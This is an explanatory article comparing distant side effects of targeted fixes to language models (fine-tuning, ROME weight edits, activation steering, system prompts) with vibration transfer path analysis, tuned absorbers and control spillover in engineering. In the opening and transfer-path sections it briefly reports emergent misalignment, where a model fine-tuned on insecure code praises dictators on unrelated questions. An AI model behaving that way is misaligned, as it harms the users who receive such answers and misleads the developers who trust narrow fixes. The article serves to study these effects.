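# Why targeted fixes to model behaviour have distant side effects

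## What a targeted fix changes in a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers usually change a model after its initial training and before its release. They train it further to follow instructions, correct an outdated fact, or try to stop a habit such as flattering the user. Each of these is a targeted fix, a change to a trained model meant to alter one behaviour without affecting the others, but other behaviours often change too. A side effect is any unintended change in behaviour caused by the fix, and it is distant when the affected behaviour has no evident link in topic to the target.

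### One set of weights for every answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains that pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers it uses to predict the next token from the text so far, to reduce its prediction error. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A model uses the same weights to answer a question about tax law and to write a limerick. Some newer designs send each token through only part of the network, but even these have no separate part for each behaviour that an engineer could correct on its own.

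The computation runs through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. A standard layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position and seems to do much of the work of recalling facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

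$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, and the formula omits a rescaling step. The intermediate values are the model's activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed unless someone changes them. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A small change in an early layer can therefore affect many outputs.

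### Directions that overlap

The residual stream at any moment is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. Many concepts, such as "this text is in French", seem to correspond to directions in that space. If a concept does, the activations' projection onto its direction should rise when the concept is present and fall when it is absent, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations should change what the model does. Researchers have found such a direction for refusal, and moving the activations along it makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues regard the idea as only a useful approximation, since some concepts take curved or multi-dimensional forms. They also point out that finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others. If a fix blocks only one direction, the behaviour may still occur through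 another.

A space of $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but models appear to represent far more concepts than that. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as an example. Researchers extracted millions of features (directions or similar structures that stand for concepts) from the model, although its internal dimension is orders of magnitude smaller. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores concepts along nearly perpendicular directions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

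The price is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the basic model, in which the activation vector is a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each scaled by the strength $f_i$ of its feature, so that $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$. If every direction has length one, reading off feature $j$ by projection gives

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

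The first term is the value we want, and the sum is the interference. For example, suppose three directions in a plane, each representing a concept, are 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −1/2. If only the second concept is present, at strength 1, reading along the first direction gives −1/2 instead of 0. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, and the errors rarely add up to a large one as long as few concepts are active at once.

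Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. It was meant to explain why single neurons respond to several concepts, but Barez and colleagues note that this can also happen without superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines the effects of crowding more directly, in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. It calculates how strongly each token directly promotes every possible next token. The strongest such connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still works because other contributions outweigh the connection, and the researchers see no reason for it to be so large except that everything has to pass through the same narrow stream. A fix that weakened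 those other contributions might expose connections of this kind, though the experiment did not test one.

### Ways of changing behaviour

Developers can make a targeted fix by changing the model's weights, with methods such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, low-rank adapters, weight editing and unlearning. They can also use activation steering or a system prompt, which leave the weights unchanged.

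Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour, each a prompt with a good answer. It slightly adjusts all the trainable weights to make those answers more likely. This takes much less computation than pre-training. According to figures that Türkoğlu reports, supervised fine-tuning for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, used about 0.1 per cent of the computation used to pre-train the largest model.

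In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. The score may come from a rule, such as whether a sum is right, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. InstructGPT was trained with the second kind of score, and its results on some public language tests fell, a side effect now called the alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pre-training updates back in reversed part of the drop, but translation stayed worse. Developers now often combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, a shift that *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces through recent applications.

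A low-rank adapter lets either kind of training use fewer computing resources. The original weights stay fixed, and training fits only a small addition to them (*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, 2026). A layer with weight matrix $W$ then computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest possible adapter (rank 1) has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. An adapter still counts as a weight change because the layer computes with different weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that sometimes follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

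Weight editing targets a single fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes causal tracing, the test that methods such as ROME and MEMIT rely on. Researchers swap or remove activations at one layer after another and see where this changes the model's answer most. For facts, the most important layers tend to be a few MLP layers in the middle of the model. There, the subject of a sentence produces a characteristic pattern of activations, and the MLP outputs a value that shapes the answer. The edit changes the MLP's weights so that the same pattern produces a new value. Other editing methods store the correction in an external module and leave the weights as they are.

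Unlearning is an attempt to remove something from a model, such as the text of a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for making a weapon. A common method is to train the model further so that unwanted answers become less likely on one set of texts, while keeping its behaviour steady on a second set. This training changes weights throughout the network or in selected layers, and steady behaviour on the second set gives little assurance about topics that set leaves out.

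Activation steering acts while the model is running. An engineer picks a direction $\phi$, such as one for refusal or politeness, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha\phi$. Interference then shifts the reading along any other direction $w_j$ by $\alpha\,(w_j \cdot \phi)$. If the engineer adds the vector at every token, this interference is always present, whereas a concept in ordinary text interferes only when it appears. Removing the vector restores the original model.

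A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before the conversation. The model reads it as extra tokens, so it changes the model's activations but not its weights. Prompts can considerably change how a model performs without any training. Türkoğlu reports that GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia test rose from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. A prompt's effects can also spread beyond its topic. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared its answers with those of the same model without the instruction, using groups of prompts written to test the other 35 personas. In about 65 per cent of these groups, an automated comparison of the answers recovered the planted persona. Some spread is expected because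 a persona is a broad instruction, but the result shows that an intervention can affect answers on other subjects without changing any weights.

### Consequences, damage and distant change

Some of the side effects of a targeted fix are desirable. If an edit changes the team a model gives for the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should change too. The usual problem with these further changes is that they don't happen. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 5,000 edits with questions about what follows from each. The editing methods they tested could insert the new fact, but the edited models often got its implications wrong. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, gave the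 best results.

Nearby damage affects facts about the edited subject that should not have changed. For example, one edit in the same benchmark gives the musician Prince an extra sibling. The edit has caused nearby damage if the model then names a different mother for him or no longer names Tyka Nelson as his sister. A developer can test for this fairly easily, because they can work out what to ask from the subject of the edit.

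The subject of a fix gives no hint of its distant effects. Baser and colleagues illustrate this with an update to a political fact that changes a model's answer about an unrelated piece of music. Pope and colleagues found a real case in which a model described entertainers as political figures after an edit about Tirana, the capital of Albania, made with ROME. Fine-tuning can have effects much further from its subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code may praise dictators when answering questions unrelated to code.

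Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for changes that the model ought to make, whereas Baser and colleagues use it for changes that nobody asked for. The difference matters when reading results because an editing method can do badly in both senses at once. For example, it can leave Messi in the French league while disturbing a fact about a song.

Calling a side effect "distant" is also a human judgement about topics. Baser and colleagues attribute these changes to closeness inside the model, where unrelated facts may have similar activations. If they are right, a list of related topics is a poor guide to where side effects will appear, and anyone looking for them must also examine the model's internals.

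### Source, path and receiver

When a car's cabin hums, the vibrating part may be some way from the panel that radiates the sound, and several routes may connect them. Mechanical engineers have long used transfer path analysis, a family of test methods, to work out which source and which route are responsible. *General framework for transfer path analysis* (van der Seijs, de Klerk and Rixen, 2016) divides the system into a source, an interface where the vibrating component meets the passive structure, and a receiver where the response is measured. Applied to language models, the source of a side effect is the training data and rewards that drive it. The path is the internal directions and weights that the targeted behaviour shares with other behaviours. The receiver is the tested behaviour in which the effect appears. In the insecure-code case, the source is the 6,000 examples, the receiver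 is the answers about dictators, and the path is whatever inside the model connects them. Separating the three is useful because each requires different evidence and offers a different place to intervene.

This framing is borrowed from noise engineering. A search of the research literature and the web found no published transfer path analysis of a language model, so a source-path analysis for models is a proposal that combines techniques researchers have tested separately. Noise engineers do use neural networks as tools. *Supervised Source Separation of Electric Vehicle Interior Noise* (2026), for example, uses a transformer to separate the sounds inside a car. Language model research that borrows from engineering has drawn mostly on control theory, the study of steering systems by feedback. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys that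 work, which covers prompts, weight edits and interventions on activations.

The closest related idea comes from physics. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how much a component of a small language model, such as one attention head, would respond if the training data shifted slightly, say towards legal text. They call this first-order response a susceptibility. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same quantities to relate changes in data to changes in internal structure. Disturbing a model to learn about its structure is therefore not new, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) acknowledges. That paper also asks whether the response would be the same if training were actually continued in more than one run, which the susceptibility framework does not address. Anyone tracing the side effects of a fix has to consider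 this too, because two runs of the same fix may have different side effects.

An engine mount stays much the same while the engine shakes it, but training changes a model's weights, so it can alter the path along which its own effects spread. This difference affects every idea borrowed from engineering.

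## How engineers trace a vibration and predict a repair

Engineers who use transfer path analysis assume that the structure's properties stay constant during the test and that the structure is linear, meaning that doubling the force doubles the response and the effects of several forces add. The earliest studies were perhaps military, according to van der Seijs and colleagues, because navies wanted to stop engine vibrations from revealing their ships and submarines. Later work on aircraft dealt with fatigue and flutter, and most recent methods serve car makers, whose customers expect a quiet cabin.

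### Adding up the paths

Nobody can put a sensor on every force inside a running engine. Combustion, unbalanced shafts and meshing gears all shake it at once, often in places that no instrument can reach. Engineers instead describe the engine by the forces at its interface with the body, since any vibration that travels through the structure has to pass through there. (Sound that travels through the air needs a separate calculation.) The analysis has four steps:

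1. Run the machine and record the vibration near its mounts and at the receiver.
2. Measure the transfer functions with the machine switched off, often by striking the structure with a hammer that records its own force and noting the response elsewhere.
3. Work out the loads at the interface from these measurements.
4. Multiply each load by its transfer function to get the contribution of each path.

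The order varies, and some methods skip a step. Choosing a repair comes afterwards.

The multiplication in step 4 follows from linearity. If a force $f_1$ acts alone at point 1, the response at point $i$ is $Y_{i1}f_1$, where $Y_{i1}$ is the transfer function from point 1 to point $i$. A force $f_2$ acting alone at point 2 gives $Y_{i2}f_2$. When both act, the responses add, and the same goes for any number of forces:

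$$u_i(\omega) = \sum_j Y_{ij}(\omega)\, f_j(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is frequency. It matters because a structure may transmit a low hum but block a high whine. At each frequency, every term is a complex number with a size and a phase, which is the timing of the vibration within its cycle. Contributions reinforce each other when they are in phase and cancel, fully or partly, when they are in opposite phase.

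Suppose an engine rests on a front mount and a rear mount. At one frequency the front mount transmits a force of 10 newtons (N) and the rear mount 4 N. The transfer functions to the driver's ear are 0.02 pascals (Pa, the unit of sound pressure) per newton for the front mount and 0.06 for the rear. The front mount therefore contributes 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 Pa and the rear mount 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 Pa. The rear mount contributes more, although its force is less than half as large. If the two contributions are in opposite phase, the driver hears only the difference, 0.04 Pa.

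An engineer who notices the 10 N force and isolates the front mount removes the sound that was cancelling most of the rear mount's contribution. That leaves 0.24 Pa in the cabin, six times as much as before, or about 16 decibels more. Isolating only the rear mount would also make the cabin louder, at 0.20 Pa. Reducing the rear force by just a sixth, from 4 N to 3.33 N, would work better because it brings the sum to zero, though only at this frequency and only while the phases stay the same.

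The example treats the 4 N at the rear mount as fixed, but a softer front mount lets the engine move differently, which can also change the force at the rear. To predict a repair's effect accurately, engineers need a description of the engine that does not depend on what it is bolted to.

### Contact forces and blocked forces

The force that passes through a mount in a running car is a contact force, and it depends on both sides of the joint. For a single joint the reason takes two lines of algebra. Let $v$ be the velocity at which the engine's attachment point would vibrate if the engine hung free. Let $Y_A$ be the velocity per unit force at that point on the engine, and $Y_B$ the same quantity on the car body. If a contact force $g$ acts between them, the engine's side of the joint moves at $v - Y_A g$ and the body's side at $Y_B g$. The two sides are bolted together, so these velocities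 must be equal:

$$v - Y_A g = Y_B g \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{v}{Y_A + Y_B}$$

The body's property $Y_B$ appears in the result, so a different body would give a different force. The blocked force is the one needed to hold the attachment point still. Setting $v - Y_A f_{bl} = 0$ gives

$$f_{bl} = \frac{v}{Y_A}$$

which contains only properties of the engine.

Suppose $v$ is 10 mm/s and $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are both 1 mm/s per newton. The contact force is then 5 N and the blocked force is 10 N. If a more flexible body raises $Y_B$ to 4, the contact force falls to 10/5 = 2 N and the joint moves at 4 × 2 = 8 mm/s. An engineer who reused the old contact force would predict 4 × 5 = 20 mm/s, which is 2.5 times the correct value. Reusing the blocked force gives the right answer if the engineer applies it to the whole assembly, with the engine attached but switched off. The joint's velocity per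 unit force is then $Y_AY_B/(Y_A+Y_B)$ = 0.8 mm/s per newton, so the predicted velocity is 0.8 × 10 = 8 mm/s.

A force measured against a rigid wall can reproduce the vibration of a flexible body. *Blocked forces (active characterisation)*, an online text on predicting vibration, explains why with an argument that needs no equations. If extra forces hold the joint perfectly still while the engine runs, no vibration can enter the body, so those forces must be producing a vibration there equal and opposite to the engine's. If the engine is then switched off and the forces stay on, only the opposite vibration remains. Reversing the forces makes the body vibrate exactly as the engine alone would make it vibrate.

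Siemens' *Blocked Forces versus Contact Forces in Transfer Path Analysis (TPA)* tests twice whether forces determined in one assembly can predict vibration in another. The calculated example has four masses joined by springs and dampers, two forming the source and two the receiver, with a force of 1,000 N acting on the source at frequencies up to 1,000 Hz. After the engineers replaced the receiver, the blocked force still gave the new receiver's velocity correctly, but the original contact force did not. They then measured a physical source on a test rig and predicted the vibration after moving it to a different fixture. The prediction from blocked forces was close to the measured vibration, while the one from contact forces differed from it substantially.

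Blocked forces can predict vibration at the interface and in the receiver, but not in the engine itself. They also depend on where engineers draw the line between source and receiver. If engineers count the rubber mounts as part of the engine, they can predict the effect of a new car body but not of new mounts, because changing the mounts changes the source. *Component replacement TPA* (Meggitt, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) derives a correction for this case, which needs extra data on the old and new mounts and on the source. Mounting a machine may also alter what happens inside it. If bolting down a gearbox bends its housing slightly, the gears no longer line up and may shake much harder than they did on the test rig.

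When a language model is fine-tuned, the weight change that a set of training examples produces depends on the model's starting weights, so it resembles a contact force more than a blocked force. A training set may not have a counterpart to the blocked force, a property that would predict its effects in any model.

### Three families of methods

Van der Seijs and colleagues derive eleven methods and sort them into three families. Engineers use one family, the classical methods, to find the contact forces in an existing product. They can fit force sensors between the engine and the body, but there is seldom room. If the mounts are flexible, they can multiply a mount's stiffness by the difference in movement between its two ends. More often, they measure vibration near the mounts and calculate the forces that caused it.

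Component-based methods are designed to find blocked forces or an equivalent. Engineers can measure these forces directly by clamping the engine to a very stiff rig, but no rig is rigid at every frequency, and sensors measure twisting forces poorly. Hanging the engine free works in theory, but many engines cannot run that way. The in-situ method avoids these problems by leaving the engine in the car. Engineers measure transfer functions across the complete assembly and calculate the blocked forces from vibrations in the body.

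Transmissibility-based methods do not require engineers to determine the forces. In operational transfer path analysis, engineers place sensors near the likely sources, run the machine at different speeds and loads, and fit a relation between the measurements at those sensors and at the receiver, as in a regression. This is faster because they don't have to remove the engine or strike the structure with a hammer.

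| Family | What engineers measure | What they can predict | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Contact forces in the running product, and transfer functions of the receiver with the source removed | Each path's contribution in that product | The forces change when either side of the joint changes |
| Component-based | Blocked forces of the source, and transfer functions of the whole assembly | The response with a new or altered receiver | The forces change if a repair or the mounting alters the source |
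| Transmissibility-based | Vibration near the sources and at the receiver while the machine runs | A quick ranking of paths in that product | A path without a sensor can appear as part of another path |

One set of vibration recordings from a running car can serve all three families, and the choice then depends on which transfer functions the engineers have time to measure. pyFBS's *Transfer Path Analysis*, the guide to a software package for these calculations, recommends component-based methods for developing new products, since the design is still changing. It describes transmissibility as a simple option for those who only want to find the dominant path.

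### Wrong answers that fit the data

Calculating backwards from vibrations to forces means inverting a matrix of transfer functions, and small errors can grow enormously on the way. Suppose two sensors sit so close together that they respond almost identically to forces at the front and rear mounts:

$$r_1 = f_{front} + f_{rear}, \qquad r_2 = f_{front} + 1.01\, f_{rear}$$

If the front and rear forces are both 1 N, the readings are 2.00 and 2.01. If the second sensor reads 2.00 instead, an error of half a per cent, subtracting the equations gives a rear force of 0 and a front force of 2 N. These forces fit the readings perfectly, even though both are wrong. A matrix that magnifies errors in this way is called ill-conditioned.

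As a precaution, engineers usually take at least twice as many readings as there are forces to find, in places where the sensors respond differently. They can also discard combinations of forces that the sensors barely register. This reduces noise but may remove a real vibration path from the analysis.

A missing path is harder to notice. Suppose an engine mount contributes 0.10 Pa to the noise in a cabin and an exhaust hanger contributes 0.30 Pa in phase with it. Both contributions rise and fall with the engine's load, but only the mount has a sensor. An operational analysis will attribute the full 0.40 Pa to the mount, and the predicted total will match the measured noise at every load. Isolating the mount will remove 0.10 Pa instead of the expected 0.40. Van der Seijs and colleagues warn of this problem, since engineers can't tell from a matching total that a source is missing. In the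 classical and in-situ methods too, an unrecognised source distorts the forces that engineers calculate for the others.

A good test therefore has to alter the receiver, for example by adding a mass to it. Engineers then measure the new transfer functions and predict the altered structure's vibration from the old blocked forces. A common but weaker check is to leave a sensor out of the calculation and see whether the calculated forces predict its reading. *Blocked forces (active characterisation)* recommends this check as a first step, but cautions that an analysis can pass it with excellent agreement and still fail badly when engineers use the forces in another assembly.

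### Predicting the effect of a modification

Engineers can also use transfer functions to predict the effect of a repair before building it. *Structural Modifications Using Frequency-Response Functions* (Özgüven, 1990) presents a general method that works with measured or calculated functions. *Structural dynamic modification* (Sestieri, 2000) sets out the algebra for masses, springs, dampers and absorbers. The simplest case is a spring of stiffness $k$ between a point $a$ on the structure and a fixed support.

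Let $Y$ now stand for displacement per unit force. Without the spring, a force $f_j$ at point $j$ would move point $a$ by $Y_{aj}f_j$. The spring pulls back with a force $-k u_a$, which itself moves point $a$, so

$$u_a = Y_{aj}f_j - Y_{aa}k u_a \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_a = \frac{Y_{aj}f_j}{1 + kY_{aa}}$$

The spring's force also travels from $a$ to every other point $i$, where it adds $-Y_{ia}k u_a$ to the response. Dividing by $f_j$ gives the change in the transfer function from $j$ to $i$:

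$$\Delta Y_{ij} = -\frac{Y_{ia}\,k\,Y_{aj}}{1 + kY_{aa}}$$

With $Y_{aa} = 0.5$, $k = 2$, $Y_{ia} = 0.3$ and $Y_{aj} = 0.2$, the numerator is 0.12 and the denominator is 2, so the change is −0.06.

Points $i$ and $j$ can both be far from the spring. The size of the change depends on how strongly a force at $j$ moves point $a$ and how strongly a force at $a$ moves point $i$. If both are large, a spring at one end of a structure can alter a response at the other. The change is zero only if one of these two transfer functions is zero. A similar product appears when someone edits a weight matrix in a language model.

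Whether the change is an improvement depends on the original response. If $Y_{ij}$ was 0.06, the spring cancels the response at $i$ completely. If it was −0.05, the new value is −0.11 and the response more than doubles. A single spring affects every pair of points on the structure, so it may reduce the response at some points while increasing it at others. As the stiffness $k$ grows, the change levels off at $-Y_{ia}Y_{aj}/Y_{aa}$, here −0.12, because point $a$ can hardly move any more.

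The formula is exact for a linear structure and needs only a few measurements, so it is useful when the structure is too complicated to model. Sestieri leaves out additions such as plates and stiffeners, because they also exchange twisting forces with the structure and ordinary sensors do not measure rotation well. Calculations from an incomplete list of the structure's modes, its natural patterns of vibration, are less reliable. In an example with six masses, Sestieri adds a spring between two of them and shows that this couples the modes. An engineer who had kept only three of the six modes would miss their coupling to the other three and could not easily predict the size of the error.

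The denominator also determines where new resonances will appear. A resonance is a frequency at which a small force produces a very large response. In an undamped structure, the modified response becomes infinite where $1 + kY_{aa} = 0$. The same formula applies to an added mass $\delta m$, which acts like a spring of stiffness $-\omega^2\delta m$. Çakar (2018), in *A method for shifting natural frequencies of a dynamic system*, works backwards from this condition to find the masses that will move a resonance to a chosen frequency.

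Çakar's numerical example is a system of six 1 kg masses joined by springs, which has six resonances. The aim was to lower the second and fourth by 10 per cent. Adding 0.87 kg at point 1 and 0.52 kg at point 5 did this exactly, but also shifted the other four. The third fell by about 15 per cent, more than either target. Adding masses at points 2 and 5 met the same targets and lowered the third by less than 4 per cent, but lowered the fifth by 16 per cent. For some other pairs of points, the calculated solution required removing more than 2 kg from a 1 kg mass, which is impossible.

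All of these solutions are equally good if you check only the two target frequencies. Çakar could set two frequencies with two masses, but could not also keep the other four unchanged. Çakar needed six masses to specify all six frequencies.

### One resonance becomes two

Engineers have understood the side effect of one repair, the tuned absorber, for about a century. The absorber is a small mass on a spring, attached to a machine that shakes too much at one frequency. The builder chooses the mass $m$ and the spring's stiffness $k$ so that $\sqrt{k/m}$ equals that frequency. When the machine starts to vibrate, the small mass swings in the opposite direction, and its spring exerts a force on the machine that balances the disturbance.

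The modification formula covers this case too. Seen from the machine, the absorber behaves like a spring to ground whose stiffness changes with frequency:

$$k_{abs}(\omega) = -\frac{k\,m\,\omega^2}{k - m\omega^2}$$

At the tuned frequency the denominator is zero and the stiffness becomes infinite, so the attachment point stops moving. *The Theory of the Dynamic Vibration Absorber*, by Ormondroyd and Den Hartog, describes how an absorber without damping removes vibration at its own frequency entirely but leaves the machine with two other critical speeds.

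Their position depends on the ratio $\mu$ of the absorber's mass to the machine's. Suppose the machine's own resonance is also at the tuned frequency $\omega_0$. Solving the equations of motion for the two masses gives resonances where

$$\left(1 - r^2\right)^2 = \mu r^2, \qquad r = \omega/\omega_0$$

For an absorber with 5 per cent of the machine's mass, $r^2$ is 0.80 or 1.25, so the absorber replaces a resonance at 50 Hz with two, at 44.7 and 55.9 Hz. If the absorber has 1 per cent of the machine's mass, the two new resonances are at 47.6 and 52.6 Hz.

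A light absorber is cheaper and easier to fit, but it works only over a narrow range of driving frequencies. According to *Multiple Degree of Freedom Systems*, an open textbook chapter from the University of Alberta, if the driving frequency drifts slightly, the machine may resonate again and could shake more than it did without the absorber. For this reason, Ormondroyd and Den Hartog recommended the undamped version only for machines that run at constant speed. Adding damping makes the absorber useful for variable-speed machines as well.

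To find the new resonances, an engineer has to test the repaired machine across the frequencies around 50 Hz, including those where the original machine gave no trouble. An engineer who tested it only at 50 Hz would find no vibration and conclude that the repair was perfect.

### Spillover in active control

Active vibration control uses sensors, a computer and actuators instead of a passive absorber. The computer compares the sensor readings with a model of the structure and calculates the forces that should reduce the vibration. A flexible structure has, in theory, infinitely many modes, so the model has to leave most of them out.

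Balas (1981), in *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, studied vibration control for a proposed satellite that would collect solar power in orbit and beam it to Earth. Large space structures like this might measure up to 100 kilometres, with many resonances below 1 Hz and very little natural damping. Modelling more modes improved accuracy but slowed the computer, and late commands could make the vibration worse, so the designer had to choose a few modes to control.

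The structure still vibrates in the omitted modes. This motion moves the sensors and contaminates their readings, which Balas calls observation spillover. The actuators also shake the omitted modes along with the ones they are meant to control, which is control spillover. When both occur, they create a feedback loop around modes that the computer does not model.

A simplified case shows how this loop can become unstable. Let a sensor measure velocity and let an actuator push against the measured motion with strength $g$, the gain. Write $q_m$ for the mode the engineer wants to damp and $q_r$ for an omitted one. The sensor picks them up with strengths $c_m$ and $c_r$, and the actuator pushes the omitted mode with strength $b_r$. The omitted mode then follows

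$$\ddot q_r + \left(d_r + g\,b_r c_r\right)\dot q_r + \omega_r^2 q_r = -g\,b_r c_m\,\dot q_m$$

where $d_r$ is its natural damping, $\omega_r$ its frequency, and dots mean rates of change. The right-hand side is the disturbance that comes from controlling the other mode. The term $g\,b_r c_r$ comes from the unintended loop. If the omitted mode moves the sensor and the actuator in opposite directions, $b_r c_r$ is negative, and the controller takes damping away. With natural damping of 0.02 and a loop term of −0.03, the total is −0.01. Provided that the two modes are well apart in frequency, the omitted mode then grows instead of dying out.

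Engineers can remedy this by filtering the omitted mode out of the sensor signal, which makes $c_r$ in the same equation effectively zero and breaks the loop. The actuator still shakes the mode, but natural damping limits the vibration. For example, a controller with one sensor and one actuator at different places on a simply supported beam can control three modes well while destabilising a fourth. Filtering the sensor signal cures the instability and leaves only negligible control spillover.

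Turning up the gain makes the target mode die out faster, but the omitted mode loses more of its damping. An engineer who watched only the target mode would see steady improvement until the beam began to shake in the omitted one.

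## Why changing one output changes others, and how well this can be forecast

The structural modification formula predicts how fitting a spring at one point changes the response between any two other points. For language models, one similar formula gives the effect of an edit to a single weight matrix, and another approximates the effect of one training step. Engineers can calculate both effects before changing a model, so researchers have been able to test such calculations as forecasts.

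### An edit to one weight matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a fact-editing method that alters one matrix $W$ in one MLP layer. The matrix receives a key vector $k$, the internal activation for a given input, and outputs a value $Wk$. (In this section $k$ is always a key, not a stiffness.) For facts, the most important key usually occurs at the last token of the subject's name. The key for "Space Needle" produces a value that later layers can use to produce "Seattle".

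To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W = W + D$ that turns the subject's key $k_*$ into a new value $v_*$ and disturbs other keys as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be a large sample of other keys. If $W$ already fits those keys as well as any matrix can, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \|DK\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad Dk_* = v_* - Wk_*$$

The standard method for a constrained minimum (Lagrange multipliers) gives $D\,KK^T = \Lambda k_*^T$, where $\Lambda$ is an unknown vector. Write $C = KK^T$. This is, up to scale, the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), and it records which components of the keys tend to occur together. Then $D = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$, and the constraint fixes $\Lambda$:

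$$D = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The matrix has rank one, so whatever key it receives, it adds a multiple of the same vector. For another key $k$, it adds

$$Dk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The first factor is the intended change. The fraction is a single number, the share of that change that leaks to $k$.

Take $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $k = (0.6, 0.8)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the share is just the inner product of the two keys, and 60 per cent of the edit leaks. Now suppose the two components tend to occur together in ordinary text, so that $C$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 off it. The factor 1/0.64 in $C^{-1}$ cancels, and the fraction becomes

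$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8}{1} = 0.12$$

Only 12 per cent leaks. The edit now responds to a key's first component minus 0.6 times its second, so it is less sensitive to keys that have both components.

This protection depends on the sample used to estimate $C$, which Meng and colleagues drew from keys the model produced while processing Wikipedia text. In the example, a key such as $(0.6, -0.8)$ would be rare in the sample, and its share of the change is 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08, slightly more than the edited key's. The correction reduces the average squared leak over the sample by 36 per cent, but an input unlike the sample can receive more of the change than it would have without the correction.

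### Why paraphrases and unrelated inputs share an edit

The same subject produces slightly different keys in different sentences, because the preceding words affect the activations. ROME therefore computes $k_*$ by averaging the subject's keys over 50 short random openings. The edit still has to work for wordings whose keys differ from this average.

Suppose a paraphrase has a share of 0.8, and that 0.8 of the change is enough to turn "Seattle" into "Paris". Any other input with a share of 0.8 receives the same added vector, whatever it is about, because the formula contains only keys. If a developer strengthens the edit to reach more distant paraphrases, the vector added to unrelated inputs grows in the same proportion. The answer to an unrelated input stays the same only if later layers respond differently to the added vector.

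An edit is most likely to affect other questions about the same subject. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key at the end of the name, and both receive the whole change. ROME is designed to limit the damage by choosing a $v_*$ that keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, but this doesn't always work. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports failures with both ROME and its successor, MEMIT. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also tended to give "Syria" as the language he speaks.

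Meng and colleagues measured how far several methods reach with a set of false facts. For each edit they tested two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, the neighbours might include the Louvre. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Method | New fact preferred (%) | New fact preferred in rewordings (%) | Old fact still preferred for neighbours (%) |
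|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, no limit | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND, a network trained to predict weight changes for this kind of edit | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Among the three other methods, those that carried the edit over to more rewordings also damaged more neighbours. Limited fine-tuning preserved most neighbours but missed about half the rewordings, while MEND reached nearly all the rewordings but damaged nearly all the neighbours. ROME did much better, which suggests that its choice of layer and its use of $C$ help, although the neighbours' score still fell by 2.7 points.

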